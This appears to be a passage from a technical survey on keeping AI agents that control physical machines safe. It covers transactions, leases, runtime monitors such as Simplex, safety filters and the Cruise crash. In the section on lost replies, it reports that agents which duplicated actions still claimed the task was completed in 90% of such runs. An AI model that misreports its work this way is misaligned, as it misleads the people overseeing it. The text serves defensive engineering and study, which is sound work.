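A transactuation is a block of code with rules for handling unavailable sensors and failed device commands. The programmer specifies which sensors the block needs, the time window for their readings and how many of them must be available. The programmer also sets how many device commands must succeed before the program may keep its changes to soft state.

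| Rule | For sensors | For device commands |
|---|---|---|
| All | Turn on the indoor cameras only if every presence sensor has a recent reading. | Mark the home as safe only if every door has locked. |
| Any | Control a fan using whichever humidity sensors work. | Record that the alarm is ringing if at least one siren works. |
| None | Run even if readings are missing. | Keep the changes even if commands fail. |

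The runtime, Relacs, executes a transactuation in three phases. It first reads the sensors and checks the sensing rule. It then runs the code without sending any device commands and stores the results provisionally. Finally, after all earlier transactuations in the same chain and all those whose results the code used have finished, it sends the commands and waits for acknowledgements. For the dairy, a programmer could chain two transactuations so that the command to open B goes out only after A's controller has acknowledged closing.

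If too few acknowledgements arrive in time, Relacs restores the soft state and runs the programmer's failure code, which might notify the user. It also reruns any transactuations that relied on the failed one. The devices stay as they are, so if three of four doors have locked, those three remain locked, but the program doesn't mark the home as safe.

A missing acknowledgement can make this rollback wrong. If valve A opens but its reply is lost, Relacs restores a flag marking A as closed, and another program that relies on the flag can then open B. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest setting such flags to a conservative value. In the dairy, the failure code should mark A as open or unknown until somebody measures its position.

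Delays can also undermine safety conditions. Relacs checks the age of sensor readings in the first phase, but its rules for starting the last phase don't include a new check. The component that starts the last phase was sometimes up to five seconds late, so a reading that was recent enough when checked could be too old when the device moved.

The team rewrote ten programs to use transactuations and injected failures by dropping messages. Transactuations resolved some of the resulting faults automatically and notified the user of others. The rewritten programs totaled 703 lines of code, compared with 596 for versions without failure handling and 1,879 for versions with handwritten failure handling, which still didn't isolate programs from each other.

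When nothing failed, the transactuations took about 1.5 times as long as the versions without failure handling. Failures added more delay, because Relacs waited four seconds before it declared a smart switch failed and ten seconds for a door lock. The experiments used simulated devices with delays measured on four real ones, including a lock that took 3.6 seconds on average and up to 9.8. The results therefore show how the software handles missing messages, but not how it handles jammed bolts or wrong readings.

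### Locks in a smart home

*Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that locks devices, which transactuations don't do. When a user starts a routine, such as closing the window and then turning on the air conditioning, the home's hub gives the routine a lock on each device it will use. If one lock is unavailable, the routine releases the others and tries again, which prevents two routines from each holding a device that the other needs.

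Locks can make short routines wait a long time, so SafeHome lets a routine lend its lock on a device to another routine when it doesn't need the device. The lease ends after 1.1 times the expected duration of use, and a borrower that hasn't finished by then has to abort. With its most permissive rules for running routines at the same time, SafeHome was at most 23% slower than running commands without coordination, and the home still ended up in a state that the routines could have produced by running one after another.

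Users can mark a command as optional, so that a broken lamp doesn't prevent a door from locking. If a required command fails, SafeHome undoes the earlier ones. Ahsan and colleagues note that some effects, such as 15 minutes of watering, can't be undone. In those cases SafeHome runs an undo procedure that the user has written, or returns the device to its previous setting, which turns the sprinkler off but leaves the lawn wet.

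These locks exist only in the hub. They keep other routines from using the coffee maker, but anyone can still press its button. At the dairy, such a lock on valve A would not stop a technician from opening it by hand. To keep the condition "A is closed" true, engineers need the valve's own controller to reject commands to open it, and perhaps a padlock on the handle.

### Breakers and railway signals

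Electricity companies use a procedure called select-before-operate for the breakers that connect and disconnect power lines. The operator first sends a message selecting a breaker. Its controller checks whether the breaker is available, reserves it for that operator and confirms the selection. The operator then sends a second message to open or close the breaker. The controller refuses a command that comes from someone else, is for a different breaker or arrives too late.

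Selecting the breaker resembles the first phase of two-phase commit, with a time limit so that a crashed computer can't reserve the breaker forever. It helps prevent operators from switching the wrong breaker and from interfering with each other. But it reserves only the breaker. Someone could still touch the line after the selection but before the switching command, so maintenance crews need separate protection, such as earthing the line and locking the breaker open.

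Railways also have to keep a condition true after the permission ends. Before a signal shows green, the signalling system locks the points, the movable rails that determine a train's route. If the signaller changes the signal back to red when a train is too close to stop, the points must stay locked. For example, a train travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 60 seconds and 900 metres to stop. If it is only 500 metres from the signal, it will pass the red light and run over the points.

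Approach locking keeps the points locked once a train is close, until the train has passed over them or enough time has gone by for it to have stopped. Cancelling the permission prevents new trains from entering but doesn't release the points.

### When a lease ends during the action

Leases on machines should follow the railway's example. Suppose an agent has a 120-second lease on the dairy's pipe, and cleaning takes longer than expected. If the lease expires, another agent can reserve the pipe and open A while caustic solution is still flowing. If the expiry also closes B, some solution stays in the pipe, and opening A is still dangerous.

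The system should therefore check before the start that

remaining lease ≥ longest duration of the action + time to make the equipment safe + largest clock error.

If cleaning takes up to 90 seconds, closing B takes 4, rinsing takes 40 and the clocks may differ by one second, the agent needs a lease of at least 135 seconds and shouldn't start with one of 120. Renewing the lease partway through might not work, because the network could fail first.

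If an unexpected delay still uses up the time, the system should refuse new steps from the agent, except those that make the pipe safe. It should also keep the pipe reserved until measurements confirm that B is closed and the pipe is clean. The system also needs realistic estimates of how long steps take. SafeHome uses an estimate of 100 milliseconds for every short command, which would be far too short for the door lock that Sengupta and colleagues measured.

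Some systems number their leases so that a controller can reject late commands from an earlier holder, much as it rejects commands with an old version number. Rejecting a late command does not stop liquid that is already flowing.

Software can't lock the position of a hand, the grip of a wet floor or the supply of compressed air. Engineers can sometimes preserve the condition an action depends on by locking something else, for example by switching off a pump so that the pressure can't rise. Otherwise they need safety margins and sensors that monitor the condition throughout the action. Stop commands should work without acquiring a lock, since another task may be holding it when someone gets hurt.

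### A lost reply after the first command

Suppose the agent tells valve A to close and gets no reply. There are at least four explanations:

| What happened | A now | A later |
|---|---|---|
| The command never arrived. | Open | Open |
| The command is still waiting in a queue. | Open | Closed |
| A closed, and the reply got lost. | Closed | Closed |
| A jammed halfway. | Partly open | Partly open |

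The system should record the effect as unknown, rather than as done or failed, and keep B closed. The agent can then retry, query the valve, compensate or hold.

**Retrying** is harmless here, because closing a valve that is already closed changes nothing. But if the command is "add 50 millilitres of acid", a retry can add a second dose, just as a second JOG moves the belt further. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) makes the same point about payments, where such a retry duplicates the payment instead of correcting an error.

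Even commands that are harmless to repeat can be dangerous when they arrive late. Suppose the agent tried to open A an hour ago, got no reply and gave up. It now measures that A is closed and opens B. The old command then leaves its queue and opens A as well. To prevent this, A's controller should discard commands past their deadline and refuse to open A unless B is closed.

**Querying** means measuring valve A's position. A reading of "closed" from a reliable sensor is enough to continue, whichever command closed the valve, provided that nothing can reopen it. A reading of "open" is less conclusive, because the command to close it may still be on its way.

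Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before a retry can't always prevent duplicates. The request for acid may have been lost, or it may run after a long delay, and every reading is the same in both cases until the delay ends. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must eventually send it again. It will therefore also resend a request that is only delayed, and the tank will get two doses.

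A known limit on the delay solves this problem. For example, the controller might discard commands older than ten seconds, A might take four seconds to close, and readings might take one second to arrive. If a reading that arrives at least 15 seconds after the command still shows A open, the command has failed.

Li also tested nine models on simulated online services. The strongest models caused duplicates in only 0.5% of runs when a query could immediately show whether a request had succeeded, but in 56% when the request was still in progress. Better models therefore help only when the agent can check the outcome. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agents reported the task as completed.

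The most effective remedy was an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with a request and repeats on every retry. The receiver carries out only one request with each key. Offering keys for every request cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, and the remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key or changed it. A machine's controller could store keys the same way, though it could still crash after carrying out an action but before recording it.

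Agents don't always use keys correctly. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and, in some prompts, a second, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes. Letting ordinary software attach the key is safer, because the prompt's wording then can't affect which key is used.

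**Compensating** means undoing the first step, here by reopening A. This helps little while A's position is unknown, and the reply to the new command can also be lost.

**Holding** means keeping B closed and waiting. At the dairy this is safe whether A is open or closed, which is a good reason to start with A. In the reactor, holding with both cooling valves closed could cause the accident, so the designers must know before the sequence starts how long each intermediate state is safe.

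### Why undoing needs its own preconditions

Suppose A closes and B opens, but the cleaning pump then fails. A database would restore the earlier state, with A open and B closed. At the dairy, opening A would let milk into a pipe full of caustic solution. Reopening A therefore has preconditions that closing it did not. The system needs evidence that B is closed, that no command to open B is still waiting and that somebody has rinsed the pipe.

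Databases handle very long transactions as sagas, in which each step has a compensating action. A compensating action is a new command with its own effects, so it needs its own hazard analysis. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar rule in its model of online services, where the software may not undo a step while a later step that depends on it has taken effect or could still do so. For the valves, A must therefore stay closed while B is open or could still open.

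Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a planner can help agents choose between querying, waiting, retrying and undoing. The planner considers every state that fits the evidence, and a separate check blocks any action that could cause a new violation in any of those states. When the evidence was sufficient, two models completed 30 of 58 tasks with the planner's advice, compared with 9 of 58 with the evidence alone. However, the planner received a complete list of possible delays and failures, which nobody has for a real plant.

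Permission to act doesn't automatically include permission to undo the action. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, treats every compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorization. It also blocks automatic repetition of an operation while its outcome is unknown. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for asking a language model to find the compensating operation for each step. For a valve, engineers should choose the compensating operation in advance or determine that none exists.

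### Four transaction systems for agents

Four systems from 2026 apply these ideas to agents that use language models. They differ mainly in what they can hold back before it takes effect.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the four ACID guarantees of databases (atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability) to agents that analyse data. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang et al., 2026) checks device commands against written contracts, and *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li et al., 2026) coordinates several agents in a smart home.

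| System | What it holds back | What it checks | What a commit does | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | File changes and outgoing actions | The flow of data, permissions and pending actions across the task | Saves the files and sends the actions | 45 risky software workflows, with no devices |
| Agentic Transaction | The results of each analysis step | Program errors and the confidence of a language model | Adds the results to the shared workspace | 104 data-analysis tasks, with no devices |
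| ADF-EA | Each device command | The command's conditions and the evidence for earlier effects | Accepts an effect as done once the evidence confirms it | Simulated devices, households and robots |
| HearthNet | Each device command | Permission, expiry and the version of the shared record | Sends the command and logs the result | Real lights, speakers and other home devices |

Cordon comes closest to two-phase commit. It makes file changes in a separate copy and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it checks how the steps fit together. This let it stop a violation in all 45 workflows, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped only 14 in time. After a crash, it doesn't resend an action that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

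An outbox works better for sending messages than for operating valves. If the commands for valves A and B both wait in the outbox until the task ends, the agent can't measure whether A has closed before it plans the next step. To allow that measurement, engineers would have to split the task into two transactions, and the first couldn't be rolled back once committed.

Agentic Transaction discards the results of failed steps so that later steps can't build on them. With both systems using the language model Qwen3.5, it scored 74.6% on the data tasks, compared with 64.0% for the coding agent Claude Code. Its checks include comparing how confident a small language model is in a decision with and without the evidence. This may detect a poorly supported calculation, but it can't establish the physical state of a machine, such as whether a valve is closed.

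ADF-EA deals most directly with lost replies. A contract for each device capability lists the conditions for using it, its effects, the evidence that confirms them and the rules for recovery. The software distinguishes two situations that can look alike:

- If A was measurably closed and has since opened, closing it again is a repair. The software permits it when the next step needs A closed.
- If the result of closing A is unknown, the software permits only further observation or stopping. A retry needs evidence that the first attempt failed, and the contract must allow it.

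An unknown result stays on record when the agent changes its plan, so the agent can't get around the rule by renaming the action. In the main test, with 17 simulated fault and request conditions, ADF-EA sent no forbidden commands, while the three other methods sent between 10 and 14. ADF-EA also completed all 14 tasks it was supposed to complete. One of the other methods relied on idempotency keys, which the simulated devices ignored, so the comparison probably understates how well that method would work with devices that honor them.

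This caution can keep the agent from finishing tasks. In three simulated household tasks, the agent put an object into a container but never received evidence that it had done so. ADF-EA blocked four attempts to repeat the action and prevented the agent from closing the container, so all three tasks remained unfinished. In another test, a mistake in translating a task into its rules kept ADF-EA from starting one of six tasks that the other methods completed. Li and colleagues prove that the rules authorize repetitions correctly if the contracts and evidence are right, but they say this proof does not establish physical safety.

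HearthNet is the only one of the four that controlled real devices. Before each command, a root agent checks the household's rules and issues a short-lived lease that names the device, the permitted settings and the version of the shared record. The device's software rejects a command if the lease is missing, has expired or refers to an older version. In live tests, the system rejected all five outdated commands and all five commands with invalid leases. It completed four of five ordinary requests, and the fifth failed because an agent mistook one app icon for another.

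A HearthNet lease permits a command, but it doesn't stop conditions in the room from changing. The system's recovery rule would also need more care on a machine. If an agent fails while a command is in progress, the root agent may give the same task to another agent under a new lease. Repeating the command is harmless for a lamp setting but could double a dose of acid.

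## Monitoring the action while it runs and choosing a fallback

A lock can hold a door shut, but most of the conditions a command depends on can become false after the machine has started. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot's surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes. They also keep changing while it moves.

At the assembly station, the front light curtain must stay clear and the far door must stay closed until the belt has stopped again. Other conditions, such as a warning horn that has to sound first, are permissives and matter only at the start. Engineers must decide how long each precondition has to hold. Every condition that must keep holding after the start needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks the plant during the action and responds if the condition fails.

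### The timing rule

A monitor prevents an injury only if the machine stops before the danger reaches anyone:

detection time + response time + stopping time < time to harm.

Detection time runs from when the condition fails until a sensor signals the failure. Response time is how long the controller and the switch then take to cut the motor's power. Stopping time is how long the machine takes to stop after that.

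Suppose the curtain stands 0.5 metres in front of the belt and a hand moves at up to 2 metres per second. The hand then takes at least 250 milliseconds to get from the beams to the belt. Once the motor loses power, the belt slows down at 1 metre per second squared. These invented figures give the following totals at two belt speeds:

| | Belt at 0.1 m/s | Belt at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by the curtain | 20 ms | 20 ms |
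| Response of the controller and switch | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Stopping | 100 ms | 500 ms |
| **Total** | **180 ms** | **580 ms** |
| **Time to harm** | **250 ms** | **250 ms** |

The rule holds for the slow belt but fails for the fast one, which is still moving at 0.33 metres per second when the hand arrives. Engineers could move the curtain more than 1.16 metres from the belt or fit a brake three times as strong.

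Every term on the left has to be a worst-case value. If the curtain's signal went through a central store that updates every 200 milliseconds, the total for the slow belt could reach 380 milliseconds, and the rule would fail there too. A language model that needs half a minute to answer is too slow to choose the response, so engineers have to choose it in advance and build it into equipment that reacts fast enough.

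The rule also works only if stopping the machine ends the danger. If a wedged part springs off the belt at 5 metres per second, it reaches someone a metre away in 0.2 seconds, and stopping the belt doesn't stop the part. Side guards or a check for jams before the belt starts would help more than a monitor.

### Whether a check in advance can be enough

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can certify an agent's safety, because safety depends on facts that become available at different times. Their example is a care robot that a caregiver sends to three rooms. A check can determine whether the plan obeys the caregiver's instructions and the rules of the home before the robot looks around. A check of whether the corridor is fit for the robot has to wait until its sensors measure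 the corridor. Whether the robot bumps into anyone depends on its path, which doesn't exist until it moves.

For the last of these, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take two runs with the same plan and the same measured situation at the start.
2. In one run the robot arrives safely, and in the other it collides with someone.
3. A check made before the robot moves has the same information in both runs, so it gives the same verdict.
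4. That verdict either allows the collision or refuses a run that would have been harmless.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that an agent needs at least three separately certified layers, one for each kind of information. They argue that a design with fewer layers either leaves something uncertified or has the same three stages hidden inside one component.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth has a gap. Refusing a harmless run wastes time but hurts nobody. A check can therefore guarantee safety without predicting which run will happen if it allows an action only when every run the model permits is safe. The braking rule for the warehouse vehicle works this way because its proof covers any sequence of permitted commands. The argument also assumes that collisions have a positive probability even in situations where the robot may operate. That assumption no longer holds if designers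 narrow those situations until their model permits no collision, which they can do.

Bensalem and colleagues anticipate this reply, writing that certification before the movement is either a simulation or "a worst-case envelope too conservative for practical deployment". But how much a worst-case envelope restricts a machine depends on the machine and its surroundings. Suppose a robot arm needs ten seconds for a movement, people walk at up to 2 metres per second, and the arm is harmless when it stands still. To certify the whole movement in advance, the check must find nobody within 20 metres of the arm's reach. That is unworkable on an open factory floor, but inside a locked fence the envelope barely restricts the arm.

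With a monitor that can stop the arm within 0.3 seconds, the distance shrinks to 0.6 metres. The monitor still relies on a worst-case assumption, because it can't measure in advance what people will do in those 0.3 seconds. Probably the best argument for monitoring is that it greatly shortens the period that assumption has to cover.

Bensalem and colleagues also propose multiplying the layers' probabilities of success, each calculated over runs that passed the earlier layers. With illustrative values, the care robot is safe with probability 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. A second formula in the paper gives 0.826 for the same robot. Both formulas are exact, so the illustrative values must be inconsistent. The paper presents the formulas as a target for certification, but nobody yet knows how to estimate their inputs reliably for agents built on language models.

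### Handing control to a simpler controller

Lui Sha published the best-known design for such monitoring in 2001, in a paper that Crenshaw (2008) summarizes as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The design, called Simplex, works in four steps:

1. Engineers build a simple baseline controller and determine its recoverable region, the set of states from which it can always keep the plant safe.
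2. During operation, a more capable controller that nobody has verified drives the plant.
3. In every cycle, a monitor works out whether the plant could leave the recoverable region before the next cycle.
4. If it could, the baseline controller takes over.

In the warehouse vehicle, for example, the baseline controller applies the brakes, and the recoverable region contains every state from which the vehicle can still stop before it reaches the shelf.

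For machines with more complicated motion, finding the region is harder. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, uses a mathematical function whose zero line separates the unsafe states from the states where the baseline controller may start. Under that controller the plant can never cross the line, so the monitor can derive its switching rule from the function. Another option is to calculate during operation which states the plant could reach. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes such calculations, which have to finish within the computing time available in each cycle. It also notes that the baseline controller doesn't have to do the same job as the advanced one. A baseline controller for a delivery robot only has to bring the robot safely to rest.

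*SOTER* (Desai and Ghosh, 2018) turned the idea into a programming framework for robots. A programmer declares a module with an uncertified advanced controller, a certified safe controller and the safety rule the module must obey. The framework guarantees that a well-formed module always obeys its rule. Programmers can combine several modules in one robot, such as one that steers a drone away from buildings and another that lands it before the battery runs out. Desai and Ghosh tried the framework on a surveillance drone, which can't safely cut its motors when something goes wrong.

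Control should also return to the advanced controller once the danger has passed. The condition for returning must be stricter than the condition for staying with that controller, or control could switch back and forth at the edge of the region. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) tests switching in both directions with LMDrive, a model that drives a simulated car from camera images and spoken-style instructions. Its fallback is a rule-based planner with a detailed map and the exact positions of all other road users. Only a simulator can supply exact positions, so a real car would need a fallback that works with uncertain ones.

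The monitor often interrupts the advanced controller when the recoverable region is small. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, therefore give a mobile robot several fallback controllers and calculate the safe region for the current context. In their tests, the robot stayed safe both when they injected faults and when an imitation-learned controller was driving.

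Damage to the machine can also invalidate the region. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. A failed brake on the warehouse vehicle would have the same effect as a slippery floor.

All these designs are attractive because engineers can replace the advanced controller without repeating the safety argument, which is valuable when a language model changes every few months. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cautions that a common way of certifying such systems violates the conditions needed for the safety argument to carry over. The argument could come to depend on the controller if, for example, engineers set the monitor's margins using errors in a robot's position estimate measured while the old model drove slowly along the walls. A new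 model that drives fast through the middle of the hall may produce larger errors, which would make those margins too small.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter doesn't replace the controller. It changes each command just enough to keep the robot within its limits. Many filters use a control barrier function *h*, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. For a gripper moving straight towards a glass, *h* could be the distance that remains beyond a safety margin. The filter then requires

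rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*.

The distance may shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If the gripper moves towards the glass at speed *u*, the requirement becomes *u* ≤ α*h*. With α = 10 per second, the gripper may move at up to 0.2 metres per second when *h* is 2 centimetres, but only up to 0.05 when *h* is half a centimetre. The filter passes a command for 0.15 metres per second unchanged at the larger distance and cuts it to 0.05 at the smaller one. A robot with many joints has one such constraint for each guarded part, and the filter looks for the command closest to the original that satisfies them all.

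*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) adds a filter of this kind to π0.5, a foundation model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. Before the arm starts, a second model names the object that the arm must not touch, such as a glass next to the dish it should pick up. A detector finds the object in the images, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter checks every command, normally 20 times a second. In 99% of cases, a check takes at most 2.2 milliseconds, while a single call to π0.5 takes 177 milliseconds even after optimization.

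Agarwal tested the filter in simulation with hazards that moved at 5 centimetres per second. The table shows four of the six conditions, with 624 runs each:

| Movement of the hazard | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Tasks completed without filter | Tasks completed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm, then stops | 72.8% | 25.3% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| 15 cm, then stops | 53.0% | 24.5% | 65.4% | 58.5% |
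| 30 cm, then stops | 46.0% | 22.4% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| 30 cm back and forth | 59.6% | 36.5% | 68.6% | 62.8% |

Across all six conditions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the share that completed the task without one from 29.4% to 50.4%. A real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. These are large improvements, but a robot that still collides in about a quarter of its runs needs other safeguards when it works near people.

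The remaining collisions are unsurprising, because the filter's mathematical guarantee assumes a fixed hazard and exact measurements. The software updates the hazard's position only every fifth step, and in that quarter of a second the hazard moves 1.25 centimetres. The constraint also has no term for the hazard's speed. In the glass example, if the glass approaches at 0.05 metres per second while the policy keeps pushing the gripper forward, the gap settles half a centimetre inside the safety margin, where the filter makes the gripper retreat as fast as the glass advances. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

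Other filters have similar limits. *VLPSA* (2026), which covers the robot's whole body, assumes that the arm moves at the commanded speed, which can be false when the arm contacts an object. In one group of tasks, the filter nearly doubled the rate of safe success but lowered the overall success rate. Some failures happened because the policy tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains filters that follow written constraints. These filters reduced collisions, but collision rates on a grabbing task and a wiping task remained high when the filters had to find the obstacles in camera images.

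The designs differ in what they have to measure and model:

| Design | What it must measure | What it must model |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The plant's state, such as its position and speed | The plant under the baseline controller, and how far any command could move it in one cycle |
| SOTER | The state that each module's safety rule depends on | The same for each module, including the time between its checks |
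| Safety filter | The robot's posture, and the position and shape of each hazard | How a command moves each guarded part, and how the hazards move |

### Why a fallback needs its own preconditions

Sometimes no command satisfies all of a filter's constraints, for example when hazards approach from two sides. Agarwal's program then carries out the policy's original command and logs the event, so the filter gives no protection in these cases. Stopping would often be better, but it can also cause harm.

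Suppose a robot carries a 10-kilogram casting with a suction gripper, 1.5 metres above the floor. If the emergency stop cuts the power to the vacuum pump as well as to the motors, the casting falls and hits the floor, or someone's foot, about half a second later with almost 150 joules of energy. The stop is safe only if the gripper can hold the casting without power or if nobody is underneath.

Even with the vacuum on, the casting can slip if the arm brakes too hard. If the gripper can resist a force of 150 newtons along its surface and the casting's weight accounts for 98 of that, the arm can brake horizontally at no more than about 11 metres per second squared without the casting slipping. It then needs at least 0.18 seconds to stop from 2 metres per second. A gentler stop protects the load but lengthens the stopping time in the timing rule.

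A fallback therefore needs its own hazard analysis, just as a compensating action does. Engineers also have to check the fallback's conditions before the main action starts and keep them true while it runs, because it is too late to look for a safe fallback after the monitor raises an alarm. Before the arm lifts the casting, they have to test that the gripper holds without power, and they have to keep people out from under the arm's path while it moves. Simplex enforces this rule by letting the advanced controller act only while the baseline controller can still recover.

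### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco while carrying out a fallback whose precondition was false. Cruise (2024) published an investigation report that includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The pedestrian was crossing against a red light when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which was in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour and ran over her.

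The timing rule already matters for this first impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had requested braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, but it requested braking 0.25 seconds before. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision.

The car's software then had to choose between two fallbacks. After a serious frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a less serious one, it would pull over to the edge of the road, away from traffic. The software chose as follows:

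| Time after the impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly inferred a side impact and chose to pull over. |
| 1.78 s | The car came to a stop with the woman underneath. |
| 1.83 s | The car started moving again. It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres per hour. |
| 5.8 s | The software registered that one rear wheel had turned differently from the others, and ordered a stop. |
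| 8.8 s | The car came to rest. |

The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software rejected that position because the map was mislabelled. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the accident. The designers had written a rule to stop the car from driving on after hitting someone head-on, but the software acted on a guess about the place of impact as if it were certain. A car should pull over near a person only if there is evidence that nobody is under or in front of it. Otherwise, it should stay where it is. Other cars may then hit it from behind, but this is usually a smaller danger than driving over someone a second time.

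*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) criticizes the industry's term for the state the car was trying to reach, a "minimal risk condition". The standard defines this only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. No person could have intervened in the twentieth of a second between the stop and the restart, so the car itself would have had to wait for their permission.

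### When permission ends in mid-action

A supervisor may also withdraw permission while a machine is moving, even though nothing is wrong with the plant. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, separates this case from a fault or a hazard, since an action can be safe and still be unauthorized. Stopping halfway can create risks of its own, so engineers should define approved exit states in advance. For the robot with the casting, these might be:

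| Moment of the withdrawal | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| The gripper is still empty | Stop and stay still. |
| The casting is in the air | Lower it onto the nearest free rack. |
| The casting is on the rack, but the gripper still holds it | Release it and back away. |

The original permission must also cover these exits, or the robot would have to hold the casting in the air until someone authorized the next movement. The exit permission should let the robot lower this casting but not pick up another, and it should expire after a fixed time. The machine's controller should carry out the exit without asking the agent, since the supervisor may have withdrawn permission because the agent was malfunctioning.

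The right exit can depend on the reason for the withdrawal. If the supervisor has cancelled an order, the robot can lower the casting as planned, but if someone has walked underneath, the robot must hold it still. An emergency stop therefore needs its own signal, which takes priority over an ordinary withdrawal.

A withdrawal of permission can't arrive if the network has failed, so the machine also needs a rule for what to do when messages stop. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a software platform for robots whose safety layers include heartbeat monitoring and limits on the machine itself. A heartbeat is a regular message showing that a program is still running. If a robot expects one every second and starts its exit after missing three, it may act for about three seconds without valid permission. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how quickly a withdrawal reaches the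 moving parts and who approved the exit, so that investigators can establish what authority the machine had at each moment.

### Blind spots that the gate and the monitor share

Suppose the gate, the component that makes the last check, releases RESUME while someone is standing between the light curtain and the belt. A monitor that reads the same curtain will also register it as clear for as long as the belt runs. It can detect a hand that breaks the beams later, but it can't correct the gate's mistake. The monitor adds little protection if it fails for the same reason as the gate.

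Bensalem and colleagues discuss a similar problem in systems where several safety layers use the same language model. They point out that correlated failures make their estimate of overall safety too pessimistic. This is true when each layer guards against a different danger, because fewer runs fail in total when failures coincide. But when a gate and a monitor guard against the same danger, such as a hand in the belt, an injury requires both to fail, and correlation makes that more likely. For the layer that controls motion, Bensalem and colleagues suggest a physical model that shares no parameters with the language model.

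Safety filters for foundation models can easily acquire such a blind spot. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that uses the robot policy's own attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of an image influence its output. This saves computing time, but the filter may also miss an obstacle that the policy overlooks. Agarwal's filter works separately from the policy, but it depends on the model that names the hazard at the start. If that model names the wrong object, the filter protects that object for the whole run.

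A monitor can detect outdated camera images by comparing them with other data from the robot. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether the images change as the robot's joint movements and recent commands predict. If the arm is moving and the picture stays the same, the images must be old. In tests with frozen images, the system triggered a safe failure in every trial. This check doesn't reveal a person outside the camera's view.

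In the Cruise accident, the software that judged the impact relied on object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. The wheel-speed sensors didn't depend on that tracking, and they ended the dragging even though no part of the software had recognized a person under the car. A torque monitor on the conveyor's motor could similarly stop the belt when something resisted its movement, including the arm of a person the light curtain had missed, but only after the belt had caught the arm.

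## Testing the safety claim and stating its limits

Engineers can test whether a torque monitor stops the conveyor in time by letting the belt catch a dummy arm and measuring the force on it. This is fault injection, which means deliberately breaking one part of a system and observing what the rest does. Engineers need such tests to support a safety argument because normal operation provides little evidence about the argument's weak points, since the sensors nearly always work and operators rarely pause a line at the worst moment.

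### Breaking one link at a time

Each link in the argument needs its own fault. At the assembly station, with a dummy in place of the operator, the tests might look like this:

| Link | How to break it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| List of conditions | Delete the far door from the list and open the door. | Something other than the check, such as a safety switch wired to the motor, keeps the belt still. |
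| Readings | Tape a magnet beside the door switch, or freeze the store's copy of the line's mode. | The check refuses RESUME, or another sensor stops the belt. |
| Model of the plant | Load the belt heavily so that it takes longer to stop, or wedge a part. | The belt still stops in time, or a monitor reports the difference. |
| Timing | Pause the line at different moments between the check and the start. | The controller refuses the command. |
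| Replies | Discard the controller's reply to JOG after the belt has moved. | The belt doesn't move again. |
| Fallback | Jam the switch that cuts the motor's power. | A second switch cuts it. |

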